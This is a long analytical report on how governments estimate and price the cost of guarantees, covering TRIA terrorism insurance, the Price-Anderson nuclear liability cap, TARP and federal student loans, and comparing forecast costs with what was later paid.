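In early 2015, after the program had expired, CBO expected most insurers to keep offering coverage for conventional attacks such as truck bombs. A typical insurer stood to lose 8 to 12 percent of its capital in an attack, and insurers generally try to keep such losses below 20 percent. Insurers and reinsurers had also shown they could raise more capital when they saw a profitable opportunity.

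Artemis, a news service that covers catastrophe bonds, argued when reinsurance capital was very cheap that private markets could gradually take over part of the federal role. One reason they haven't is that private reinsurers can't compete with free federal reinsurance, a crowding-out effect that Beider and Torregrosa describe in *The Federal Government as Insurer of Last Resort for Terrorism Risk* (2020). The small size of the private market is therefore weak evidence that private capital is unavailable.

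Robert Hartwig, then chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, thought CBO was too optimistic. In Treasury & Risk's *CBO Calls TRIA Unnecessary* (2005), he said that turning insurance into securities requires a large number of data points, which terrorism doesn't provide. CBO partly agreed. It expected that private reinsurance would not expand enough to fully replace the federal program, so premiums would rise, coverage limits would fall and some businesses would go without coverage. A large attack could make investors withdraw, as they did in 2001.

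The case for private capital is weakest for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Reinsurers mostly refuse to cover these attacks because they have little basis for estimating the risk. By some estimates, a nuclear attack could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. One option that CBO examined would limit the federal program to these four kinds of attack and leave conventional attacks to the market.

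Ending the program wouldn't end taxpayers' exposure to terrorism losses either. Businesses could deduct uninsured losses from their taxes, and Congress would probably face demands for aid, as it did after September 11. When the coronavirus closed businesses that had no pandemic insurance, the government guaranteed about $800 billion of loans to them, and CBO expected it to forgive most of that amount. Some lawmakers have proposed pandemic insurance modeled on TRIA, and proposals for insuring AI developers also draw on TRIA.

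Other governments charge for their coverage or check its market price. Britain's program takes a percentage of the premiums that insurers collect for terrorism coverage, and raised it from 10 to 50 percent shortly before CBO's 2015 report. Australia's program buys private reinsurance for part of its own exposure, which shows what the market would charge for that part. The United States could also buy reinsurance for a small part of its exposure under TRIA. It would have to pay more in premiums than it expected to recover in claims, but it would learn the market price, which models can't supply.

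### The renewal debate in 2026

Congress has shown little interest in charging for the program. In January 2026 the House Financial Services Committee considered an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70 percent, raised the trigger to $250 million, shortened the extension to five years and required a study of an annual fee for insurers. The committee rejected it by 49 votes to 2, according to its report, *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The committee had asked CBO for a cost estimate of the bill but had not received one when it filed the report in March.

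The committee's bill, H.R. 7128, would extend the program through 2034 and leave the deductible, the co-payment, the $100 billion cap and the 140 percent surcharge unchanged. From 2029, the Treasury could certify an attack only if it caused more than $10 million of insured losses, up from $5 million. The bill would also give the Treasury 90 days to decide on certification after announcing a review, and move the final deadline for collecting surcharges from 2029 to 2036.

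According to APPA, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, the House passed the bill 373 to 15 on June 29, after a small change that the Treasury had requested to gain more flexibility on timing. The Senate unanimously passed its own extension to 2034, S. 4395, on September 28 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on some key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so one chamber has to accept the other's version or both have to compromise. Newsroom America listed a terrorism insurance bill, apparently the Senate's, among those the House was due to take up on December 8.

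## Nuclear accident liability: pricing a cap for a few operators

Other reactor operators would pay much of the bill for a nuclear accident, whereas policyholders across the country would repay some of what the Treasury spent after a terrorist attack. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes all reactor operators contribute to the damages from an accident at any one plant and limits what they owe. Congress passed it to get a new industry started, and some proposals for insuring AI developers copy its design.

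### Who pays after an accident

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for reactors of at least 100 megawatts, a group that includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States. The first layer is $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, sold by a single pool of insurers. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

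If damages exceed $500 million, the operators pay the second layer through "retrospective premiums" of up to $158.0 million for each reactor they own. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors taking part, the most that victims can collect, in billions of dollars, is

0.5 + 95 × 0.1659 = 16.3.

An accident that caused $50 billion of damage would therefore leave $33.7 billion unpaid. The law protects the operators from claims above the limit but doesn't guarantee that the government will pay victims. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate them and where to find the money.

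Victims could also wait years for the second layer, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, points out that this delay makes the payments worth less. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $158.0 million paid on that schedule is worth about 13 percent less than the same amount paid at once.

No American accident has come close to reaching the second layer. The worst, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

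The Act has almost no recorded budget cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2983 Price-Anderson Reauthorization Act of 2001* (2001) estimated that renewing it would have no budget effect, because any federal payment above the limit would need a new law. The government has made a firmer promise to the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government covers all their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, and had paid $108 million in claims over the 13 years before that estimate.

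### Whether the limit is a subsidy

Economists usually measure the subsidy as the expected harm above the liability limit, which operators never have to insure. The industry has disputed that a subsidy exists. One critic argued that there is none until an accident exceeds the limit. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in *Regulation* (2002), the Cato Institute's magazine, that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

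Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the first estimate of the subsidy, later made a stronger objection, concluding that there has been "no direct subsidy." According to Atomic Insights, the pro-nuclear blog that quotes him, he reasoned that companies in other dangerous industries also have limited liability, because they buy what insurance they can and go bankrupt if damages exceed their value.

Suppose an operator worth $10 billion, with $500 million of insurance, causes $50 billion of damage. Without the Act, victims could collect at most $10.5 billion. With it, they can collect $16.3 billion, most of it from other operators. The operator's shareholders also benefit, because they lose the plant and owe $166 million per reactor instead of losing everything. The expected harm above the limit therefore overstates what the Act saves shareholders, unless the alternative is a law requiring operators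 to insure the full damage.

Heyes also worries that the limit weakens operators' incentive to prevent a catastrophe. They would still lose the plant and their reputation in an accident, and regulators restrict how far they can cut back on safety, but he found almost no evidence on how much the limit weakens the incentive.

### Estimates from insurance premiums

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, had no record of large accidents to work from, so they inferred how often smaller losses happen from the premium for the first $160 million of coverage and used the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve to the two, which gave a probability for every size of loss, and used it to calculate the average loss above the liability limit.

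Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found a mistake in how they had read the insurance contract. If an accident causes $1 billion of damage, the insurers pay the first $160 million. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the policy covered only accidents whose total damage was below $160 million, so the insurers would pay nothing. Correcting this cut the estimates by a factor of between four and ten. CBO later used a different method, in a chapter of its 2008 study of nuclear power called *Results and Implications of the Analysis*. These are the results, not adjusted for inflation:

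| Estimate | Limit on liability | Main inputs | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | Premiums and NRC worst-case probability | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | Same | $21 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | Same, with the contract corrected | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | Same, with the contract corrected | $2.3 million |
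| CBO | About $10 billion | Engineering model and damage study | $0.6 million |

The corrected figures have problems of their own. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), give the two inputs: an average insured loss of $280,000 a year, and a probability of 8 in 10 million a year that damage exceeds $10 billion. The curve has the form

S(q) = 1/(1 + c × q^b),

where S(q) is the yearly probability that damage exceeds q million dollars, and c and b are numbers chosen to fit the inputs. If b is greater than 1, the average loss above a high limit M is approximately

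M × S(M)/(b − 1).

Setting c to 13.6 and b to 1.24 fits both inputs almost exactly. The average uninsured loss is then only about $67,000 a year with the $560 million limit and $37,000 with the $7 billion limit.

The published figures are probably so much higher because of how Heyes and Liston-Heyes, following Dubin and Rothwell, chose the curve. For each of the two inputs, they divided the value the curve implied by the value it was supposed to match. They then looked for a curve that made the product of the two ratios close to one. But a curve that is 100 times too high on one input and 100 times too low on the other also passes that test.

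The $2.3 million figure is hard to believe for another reason. On the exactly fitted curve, damage exceeds $7 billion about once in 800,000 years, so the average accident of that size would have to exceed the limit by more than $1 trillion to produce a cost of $2.3 million a year.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes tested their assumptions in a similar study of Canada, where the liability limit was C$75 million. Raising the worst-case damage from C$1 billion to C$100 billion, with its probability held at one in a million, increased the subsidy from C$0.67 million to C$164 million per reactor-year. Making a C$10 billion accident ten times as likely raised the subsidy only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. This small increase is suspicious because the accident's contribution to the average should also rise tenfold. The fitted curves seem to have depended little on the experts' probabilities.

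In the formula, the average loss grows without limit as b approaches 1. If the probability of a loss above $7 billion stayed the same, lowering b from 1.24 to 1.05 would make the subsidy almost five times as large. No data on accidents that large exist to show which value is right.

The premium is also a poor guide to expected losses. For Canada, Heyes and Liston-Heyes assumed that 30 percent of it covered the insurers' overheads and profit, but catastrophe insurers often charge several times the expected loss. The nuclear insurers may also have known no more about the risk than anyone else. In 2002, Heyes called this problem "symmetric ignorance," said he knew nothing about nuclear power, and disowned both sets of estimates, including his own.

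He guessed the subsidy could be from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a large reactor. He also said his own estimate came to 2 or 3 cents, but $2.3 million a year is only about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the range may rest on a unit-conversion error.

### Building an accident from its parts

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, by breaking it into smaller failures that have occurred before. They list events that could start an accident, such as a power cut or a burst pipe, and trace what happens if each safety system then works or fails. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure how reliable they are.

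Here is an example with invented numbers. A plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each with a 2 percent chance of failing to start, and if both fail there is a 10 percent chance that the staff can't restore power before the fuel melts. The yearly probability of a meltdown by this route is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002,

or once in 500,000 years. The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the outside power and ruins both generators. That adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years, which makes a meltdown about 50 times as likely. A complete model adds up thousands of such routes and then estimates how much radiation would escape and whom it would reach.

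CBO relied on an NRC study of this kind for the Surry power station in Virginia. The study covered equipment failures, human error, fires and earthquakes. It found that an accident starting inside the plant and killing more than 10 people would happen, on average, at most once in a million years. It gave the same ceiling for a fire-related accident killing more than 1,000.

For the damage, CBO used a Department of Energy model of a release near Philadelphia, counting $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. It concluded that an accident causing about $500 billion of damage would happen three times in 100 million years, at an average cost of $600,000 a year. But those two numbers multiply to only

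500 billion × 3/100 million = $15,000.

The average would be $600,000 if such an accident happened about 1.2 times in a million years, and that rate is close to the ceilings in the NRC study. CBO may have used those ceilings for the average and misstated the frequency. It doesn't explain the gap in the chapter, but it warns that the figure is not a precise estimate. CBO wanted to know whether the liability limit made nuclear power look much cheaper than it is, and found that even a subsidy of $6 million a year would equal 1 percent of the cost of the electricity.

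Different risk models can also give different accident probabilities for the same type of reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes collected estimates for the worst category of accident at a Canadian reactor, which ranged from 0.85 to 11 in a million per year. The analyst who gave the highest figure regarded it as a lower bound.

### The accident record

A 1975 federal study estimated that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 years in total, so that rate implies about one meltdown, but five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

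A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so the five meltdowns to date were not independent. They came from three accidents, and under the estimate the chance of at least three accidents is about 8 percent. If the meltdowns had been independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4 percent, which would be strong evidence against the estimate.

Critics of the models can argue that this correction supports their main point. The tsunami knocked out backup systems at several reactors at once, and a model that treats failures as independent makes such an event look nearly impossible. Models can include shared causes, as the Surry study did with fires and earthquakes, but only those the analyst has thought of.

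Defenders can reply that the 1975 study was about American plants, and that Chernobyl had a very different design, without the strong containment building that surrounds American reactors. The United States has had one meltdown in a large power reactor in more than 4,500 reactor-years. At the rate the study predicted, the chance of at least one in that time was about 20 percent. That meltdown released little radiation, and regulators tightened their rules afterwards.

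The record is much less informative about the catastrophes that matter for the subsidy. Worldwide there have been two very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is about one per 10,000 reactor-years. That is 100 times the frequency from the Surry study, one per million reactor-years. The United States has had none, but if its true rate were one per 10,000 reactor-years, it would still have had a 64 percent chance of having none by now.

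In a direct calculation, the choice between those frequencies affects the subsidy most. The table shows the average harm per reactor-year above today's $16.3 billion limit, for an accident at one reactor. The lower damage figure is roughly what Fukushima has cost the Japanese public, which the Congressional Research Service puts at more than $90 billion. The higher figure is CBO's.

| Frequency of a catastrophe | $90 billion of damage | $500 billion of damage |
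|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million reactor-years | $0.07 million | $0.48 million |
| Once in 10,000 reactor-years | $7.4 million | $48 million |

The worldwide frequency is probably too high for American plants, given the differences in design. But no one can confirm the engineering estimate from experience, and Fukushima showed how such estimates can fail. A reasonable analyst could therefore defend an estimate of the subsidy anywhere from well under $1 million to more than $10 million a year.

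The NRC may soon rely on these models more heavily. In 2026 it proposed rules that would let operators use numerical risk results to show that a change to a plant adds no more than minimal risk, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*.

### Expected harm and the price of full insurance

CBO defines the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full coverage and the premium for coverage up to the limit, but it calculates only the expected damage. This omits the return on the capital set aside to pay claims, which would make up most of a private insurer's premium for an accident this rare.

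If investors backed the whole layer from $16.3 billion to $500 billion for all 95 reactors and wanted an extra 4 percent a year, they would charge about $19.3 billion a year, or $204 million per reactor, on top of expected losses. As with terrorism insurance, this estimate is probably too high, because the same capital could back other risks.

Even a much smaller charge would help explain why the industry has always treated the limit as essential. Heyes quotes Vice President Dick Cheney saying that nobody would invest in nuclear plants if Congress didn't renew the Act. A subsidy of $600,000 a year seems too small to explain that claim, but it makes sense if full insurance would cost hundreds of times more or if nobody would sell it.

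### The 2024 renewal

In March 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The extension matters for new reactors, since existing ones would have kept their protection for as long as they operate. In *Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act of 2023* (2024), the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works had proposed a 20-year extension and warned that letting the Act expire would endanger the licensing of advanced reactors.

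The renewal extended the subsidy to later plants without pricing it. The subsidy's total value will depend on how many plants companies build and what kind. The liability limit for all operators rises when a new large reactor adds its share, up to $165.9 million, to the shared layer, and falls when a reactor leaves.

Operators of small reactors contribute less to the shared layer. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor, so after an accident elsewhere its operator would owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Operators of reactors below 100 megawatts, such as NuScale's 77-megawatt design, pay nothing into it. A plant with six of these reactors would need no more than $74 million of insurance under current NRC rules. The government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

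For these smallest reactors, then, the Act contains a written federal guarantee of at least $486 million per accident. The government would need to estimate its losses under that guarantee even though no such plant had operated in the United States by early 2025.

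## Forecast costs compared with what governments later paid

No large nuclear accident has tested the estimates of what the Price-Anderson Act costs. The 2008 rescue fund, called the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and the federal student loan program both have long payment records and cost estimates that budget agencies revised every year. TARP cost less than a tenth of CBO's highest estimate, while a projected gain on student loans became a large cost.

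### The Troubled Asset Relief Program

TARP allowed the Treasury to buy or insure up to $700 billion of assets at any one time. About 70 percent of what the Treasury spent went to financial institutions, mostly in return for preferred shares, which receive dividends before ordinary shares do. Because the law required cost estimates to account for market risk, CBO estimated the cost of each deal as the difference between what the Treasury paid and the market value of what it received.

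In January 2009, CBO's *The Troubled Asset Relief Program* estimated a cost of $64 billion on the first $247 billion of deals. In April, CBO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009) estimated that using the full $700 billion would cost $356 billion, up from the $189 billion CBO had projected in January. In the meantime, the Treasury had agreed to riskier deals, including more aid to the insurer AIG and grants to prevent foreclosures. Investors were also demanding higher yields from the rescued companies, and CBO used those yields to discount the expected repayments. CBO warned that the final cost could be much higher or lower.

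The estimate then fell to $109 billion in March 2010 and $25 billion that November, according to *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (Elmendorf 2010). In *CBO Reduces Projected Cost of TARP*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget research group, reported a further fall to $19 billion. The group's *A Reversal for TARP* reported a rise to $34 billion after the Treasury's holdings in AIG, General Motors and the lender GMAC lost value. The Treasury received its last repayment in September 2023, and CBO (2024) put the final cost at $31 billion on $444 billion disbursed.

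Estimates from OMB, the White House budget office, show where the fall came from. The first two columns come from the White House's *Economic and Budget Analyses*, the third from *Budgetary Effects of the Troubled Asset Relief Program*, a chapter of the 2019 budget, and the last from CBO's final report. Amounts are in billions of dollars, with gains as negative numbers:

| Program | August 2009 | February 2010 | 2019 budget | Final effect on the deficit |
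|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main bank program | 60.6 | 1.4 | −8.4 | −16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 18.7 | −6.7 | −7.5 | −8 |
| AIG | 57.8 | 49.9 | 17.4 | 15 |
| Car industry | 57.7 | 30.8 | 19.9 | 12 |
| Mortgage relief | 50.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 31 |
| Other programs | 96.1 | 2.5 | −2.9 | −3 |
| Total | 340.9 | 126.7 | 51.1 | 31 |

The last column is lower than the third mainly because it includes $18.8 billion of interest on earlier overestimates. The third column is therefore the better comparison with 2009.

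On that basis the estimate fell by about $290 billion. About a third of the fall came from the other programs, mostly loans and share purchases that OMB had allowed for and the Treasury never made. Another $18 billion came from mortgage relief, on which the Treasury spent less than planned. The remaining $173 billion, or 60 percent, came from banks, AIG and the car industry, where the Treasury spent about as much as planned but got far more back. OMB had expected to lose 27 percent of the money in the main bank program and 83 percent of the money for AIG. The government gained 7 percent on the first and lost 22 percent on the second. (It also made $17.6 billion from AIG shares that it held outside TARP, so it came out ahead on AIG overall.)

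In mid-2009, CBO expected the government to lose 10 percent on the extra investments in Citigroup and Bank of America, while OMB expected it to lose 49 percent. OMB attributes such differences mainly to timing, although both agencies had finished their estimates by the end of June.

Lucas (2024), in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?*, estimates TARP's fair-value cost at the time of the rescue at $90 billion. That is three times the eventual cash loss, even though she avoided discount rates from highly distressed markets and assumed that the Treasury would spend only another $100 billion beyond its early deals. She argues that the cash loss is the wrong measure of cost because it reflects only one of the possible outcomes.

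The banks' repayments support her view. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Thomas Flanagan and Amiyatosh Purnanandam compared the Treasury's returns with those on preferred shares that investors already held in 20 of the largest recipients. The Treasury earned 11 percent a year, while the other investors earned 39 percent over the same periods. Both investments carried similar risks, so the Treasury had paid well above the market price. It therefore subsidized the banks even though it made a cash profit, as it did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

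### Student loans

The Department of Education lends directly to students and estimates the lifetime cost of each year's loans under FCRA, without a charge for market risk. GAO's *Student Loans* (2022) added up the estimates for the $1.8 trillion of loans made from 1997 through 2021. The department had originally expected the government to gain $114 billion, or $6 per $100 lent. By 2021 it expected a cost of $197 billion, or almost $9 per $100. That estimate may still change, because no year's loans have been fully repaid.

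GAO attributes $122 billion of this $311 billion change, or 39 percent, to policy. Most of that was for suspending payments and interest during the pandemic, which GAO estimates cost about $102 billion through April 2022. The other $189 billion came from revised forecasts, including $34 billion of interest on the revisions.

The largest revisions since 2013 involved repayment plans tied to borrowers' incomes, under which the government forgives any remaining balance after 20 or 25 years. New assumptions about which plans borrowers would choose added about $70 billion to the cost, and lower forecasts of their incomes added about $68 billion. Revised default rates added $23 billion. Changes to discount rates and repayment times reduced the cost by about $99 billion.

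These plans are hard to price in advance. CBO found in 2020 that people who join them tend to borrow more and earn less than other borrowers, so forecasts based on the average borrower would be too optimistic. GAO's *Federal Student Loans* reported in 2016 that the expected cost of loans in these plans had more than doubled for loans made since 2009. In GAO's later simulation of graduate borrowers, cutting income growth from 5 to 3 percent a year raised the government's cost from $10 to $19 per $100.

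The 61 percent that GAO attributes to revised forecasts probably overstates the pure forecasting error. When the government creates a new plan, the department attributes to policy only the cost it then expects the plan to add to existing loans. If the plan later proves more popular or more generous than expected, the extra cost counts as a revised forecast. For example, the department estimated in 2008 that a package including loan forgiveness for public servants would add $4 billion to the cost of existing loans. By May 2022, the government had forgiven $9.5 billion under the forgiveness program and its later expansions, and many borrowers had yet to qualify.

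A fair-value estimate would have come closer. Market risk adds about 12.6 percentage points to CBO's subsidy rate for student loans issued in 2027. Adding that to the original estimates would have turned the gain of $6 per $100 into a cost of about $7, close to the current figure. But the estimate would have been closer for the wrong reason, because a charge for market risk isn't meant to cover a payment holiday or a wrong guess about which plans borrowers will choose.

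### Estimates and outcomes

The table compares one estimate for each program with what happened later. The estimates measure different things, so some of the gaps between estimate and outcome are not forecasting errors.

| Program | Estimate | Date | Horizon | What was later paid | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance (Ruud) | $4 billion, fair value | December 2004 | 5 years | About $73 billion for failures in 2008–2013 | Share prices from a calm period |
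| Student loans (Department of Education) | Gain of $114 billion | Yearly, 1997–2021 | Life of the loans | Cost of $197 billion, as estimated in 2021 | Income-based repayment and pandemic relief |
| Single-employer pensions (Kiska and colleagues) | $63.4 billion after premiums, fair value | September 2004 | 10 years | No net cost: PBGC's deficit shrank by $4 billion | Higher premiums and investment gains |
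| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Lucas and McDonald) | $7.9 billion, fair value | December 2004 | 10 years | $191 billion paid in, $301 billion received by 2019 | Model made a housing collapse too unlikely |
| Large banks (Kelly and colleagues) | $282 billion, value to shareholders | 2003–2009 | 1 year | $245 billion invested through TARP, for a gain of $24 billion | Estimate was not a spending forecast |
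| TARP (CBO) | $356 billion, fair value | April 2009 | Life of the program | $31 billion | Markets recovered and the Treasury spent less |
| Terrorism insurance (CBO) | $3.1 billion of spending | January 2015 | 10 years | Nothing | No attack qualified |
| Nuclear liability limit (CBO) | $0.6 million per reactor | 2008 | 1 year | Nothing above the limit | No large accident |

The gap for deposit insurance is somewhat exaggerated, since Ruud's five years ended in 2009 and some of the failures came later.

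### What years without a loss can show

The terrorism program has run for 24 years without a payment. Suppose the true chance of a payment is 2 percent every year, regardless of what happened the year before. The chance of 24 years without one is

0.98^24 = 0.62.

A clean record is therefore more likely than not, even though the program would pay out about once in 50 years on average.

An analyst can also ask how high the yearly risk, p, could be. At 95 percent confidence, the record rules out any risk that would give 24 clean years less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The highest risk it leaves open is given by

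(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117.

The record therefore doesn't rule out a yearly risk of nearly 12 percent. It would take 149 years without a loss to rule out a risk of 2 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent.

Even so, an analyst who first thought risks of 0.5 percent and 5 percent were equally likely should put about 75 percent probability on the lower one after seeing the record. But the record is easily consistent with both CBO's estimate and one several times higher.

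A loss can be much more informative, at least for testing an estimate that it was nearly impossible. Stiglitz and colleagues put the chance of the conditions that would ruin Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at no more than one in 500,000. The 2008 collapse was at least 10,000 times more likely under an estimate of 2 percent than under theirs, but only 2.5 times more likely under an estimate of 5 percent than under one of 2 percent.

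### Why a correct estimate can look too high

Even an estimate of expected loss will usually exceed the payout if large losses are rare. A guarantee with a 2 percent yearly chance of costing $50 billion has an expected cost of $10 billion over ten years, ignoring interest. But the government has an 82 percent chance of paying nothing in that time, and an auditor would then find the estimate $10 billion too high.

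Averaging over many decades would remove that problem for an expected-loss estimate but not for a fair-value estimate. The put option in the two-state market costs $9.10 and pays an average of $7. A government that gave away such a put every year would pay about $7 a year in the long run, so the fair-value estimate would look 30 percent too high even if all its assumptions were right. CBO's loss multiple for BB-rated companies is 2.4, so correct fair-value estimates of their default losses would be more than twice the average payout.

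Part of the fall in TARP's estimated cost would have happened even if the forecasts had been accurate, because the estimate included a charge for market risk. OMB explains in the 2019 budget that this charge returns to the Treasury through later revisions, as actual cash flows replace the forecasts. It doesn't say how much of the fall came from this. A better test of the forecasts would compare payouts with the expected losses used in the fair-value estimate, and agencies could make that comparison easier by publishing both numbers.

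### Many guarantees, one crisis

Analysts can learn faster by combining the records of many guarantees if losses on those guarantees are independent. Ten guarantees watched for 24 years provide 240 yearly observations. If they are independent and none suffers a loss, the highest yearly risk consistent with the record falls from 11.7 percent for one guarantee to 1.2 percent for the ten combined. But if one common shock would hit all ten, there are still only 24 independent observations and the limit stays at 11.7 percent.

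The same problem applies when losses do occur. Suppose analysts gave each of five guarantees a 2 percent chance of a large loss, and all five suffered one in the same year. If the guarantees were independent, the chance of this was about three in a billion, so the estimates were almost certainly wrong. But the analysts may have been unlucky if all five guarantees depended on the same housing market, because the chance was then 2 percent.

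The 2008 crisis hit insured banks, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the companies TARP supported at the same time, and the same recovery then helped most of them. TARP's good results on banks, AIG and carmakers were therefore not independent, and are closer to one favorable outcome than to three.

### Whether the errors lean one way

The evidence doesn't show that estimates are generally too high or too low. Several estimates that relied on market prices were much too low before the 2008 crisis, and CBO's estimate for TARP was much too high during it. Market prices may understate risk in calm periods and overstate it in a panic, which would explain this pattern, but the pattern comes from a single crisis. Researchers also study guarantees that ended in disaster more than others, so underestimates will be overrepresented among well-known cases.

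The American Action Forum, a center-right research institute, claims that official estimates of credit program costs have consistently been too low. It calculates a total shortfall of roughly $90 billion for a handful of the largest programs since FCRA took effect, and attributes it to the lack of a charge for market risk. But leaving out that charge can't explain why actual payments exceeded expected payments, since a correct FCRA estimate matches average cash flows. The shortfall is better evidence that agencies were too optimistic about repayment, or that policy changed.

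Policy changes have both raised and lowered costs. Congress increased pension premiums but also rescued multiemployer plans. The government suspended student loan payments during the pandemic and protected uninsured depositors in 2023. All three relief measures came when pensioners, borrowers or depositors were in trouble, and estimates that assumed the law would stay the same left out the cost of that relief.

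## Where the valuations go wrong

Changes in the law explain some of the gaps between estimates and payouts. Others come from assumptions in the valuation methods, and the same few assumptions failed in several programs.

### Sudden losses

Merton's formula assumes that a bank's assets move in many small steps. For a bank with assets of 100, deposits of 90 and an asset volatility of 5 percent, a year's guarantee costs about 0.03. Now add a 1 percent risk-neutral chance each year that the assets suddenly drop to 60. The insurer would lose 30, so this adds about

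0.01 × 30 = 0.30,

ten times the original cost.

A calm price history doesn't reveal that chance. The probability of 20 years without a drop is 82 percent, and an analyst who measures volatility over those years will get 5 percent. Even with the true volatility, which is about 6.4 percent once the rare drop is included, the formula gives a cost of 0.13, less than half the correct figure of about 0.33. It spreads the extra movement over many moderate changes, most of which the bank's capital absorbs.

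This problem affected the low estimates for banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008. Nagel and Purnanandam (2019), in *Bank Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default*, explain why it is especially serious for banks. A loan never repays more than the borrower owes. While borrowers' assets are worth far more than their debts, changes in the value of those assets hardly affect the bank, so its shares are steady and an analyst infers a low asset volatility. If the value of the assets falls close to what the borrowers owe, any further fall causes the bank losses and its volatility rises sharply. Ritchken and colleagues had argued that the same limit on repayment makes Merton's formula overvalue the guarantee, but in good times it can make the formula undervalue it.

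Nagel and Purnanandam fitted both Merton's model and a corrected one to the same bank share prices. For 2006, Merton's model gave the average bank a risk-neutral probability of default of about 5 percent over five years, and the corrected model gave three times that. The yearly interest premium that would compensate lenders was about 0.05 percentage points under Merton's model and nearly 0.40 under the corrected one. Because the premium increased about eightfold while the probability of default only tripled, the corrected model must also imply much larger losses in each default. The two models' estimates roughly agreed once the crisis had begun, then diverged again after 2012.

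The corrected model also did better at predicting which banks would fail. When Nagel and Purnanandam ran both models forward from mid-2006 using the later fall in house prices, Merton's model predicted a rise in average share volatility of 8 to 9 percentage points, and theirs predicted a rise of 14 to 15. The actual rise was larger, and their model came close to it only when they measured the fall using the share prices of listed property companies.

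The correction requires its own inputs, including the volatility of borrowers' assets, which Nagel and Purnanandam assumed to be 20 percent. *Real time risk dynamics in the financial sector* (Corvino, Maglione and Palazzo, 2026) estimated an average of about 60 percent from share prices and credit default swaps, although its sample also includes insurers and brokers.

Models with explicit jumps depend just as heavily on the size of the jump. In the example above, a 3 percent chance of a 5 percent drop adds only about 0.01 to the cost, because the bank's capital covers it. Lucas and McDonald tested a jump of that size for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which helps explain why it barely changed their result. Adding jumps corrects the formula, but the analyst has to estimate their probability and size from something other than recent prices. In *Assessing state support to the UK banking sector*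 (2011), Oxera acknowledges that large falls in bank assets may be more likely than large rises, but still bases its central estimate on a symmetric model.

### Prices that already include the rescue

Suppose lenders to a large bank would lose a risk-neutral average of 1 percent a year without a rescue, and they expect the government to step in 80 percent of the time. They will ask for only 0.2 percent in extra interest. The guarantee costs the government 0.8 percent of the debt each year, but an analyst who estimates the bank's default risk from its borrowing costs will put the whole risk at 0.2 percent. If lenders were certain of a rescue, they would ask for nothing extra, and the analyst would conclude that the guarantee was free when it cost the government 1 percent of the debt each year.

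Share prices are a safer source if a rescue would help only creditors, because Merton's equations already allow for that. Share prices are misleading when investors expect the government to protect shareholders too, as investors apparently did for large banks in 2007–2009. Pension insurance has less of this problem because it protects workers, not the investors who set bond prices.

Analysts can try to estimate the chance of a rescue separately. Berndt and colleagues did this for large American banks, but one version of their work put the chance before the crisis at 63 percent and another put it at 95 percent. Analysts can also use the rating agencies' stand-alone ratings. *The implicit subsidy of banks*, a Bank of England paper by Noss and Sowerbutts (2012), compared a method based on ratings with two based on option pricing. The results for British banks ranged from £30 billion to £120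 billion, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper investigates banks’ implicit subsidies*.

An article on VoxEU, an economics website, attributes the range to the different information each method uses. The ratings method depends on the agencies' subjective judgment of the bank's weakness and the government's willingness to help. The option methods use market prices, but they need a simplified rule for when a bank fails, and investors' fear can inflate the volatility estimates derived from share prices. All three estimates are large enough to show that a subsidy existed, but they are too imprecise to set a fee.

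### How the insured respond

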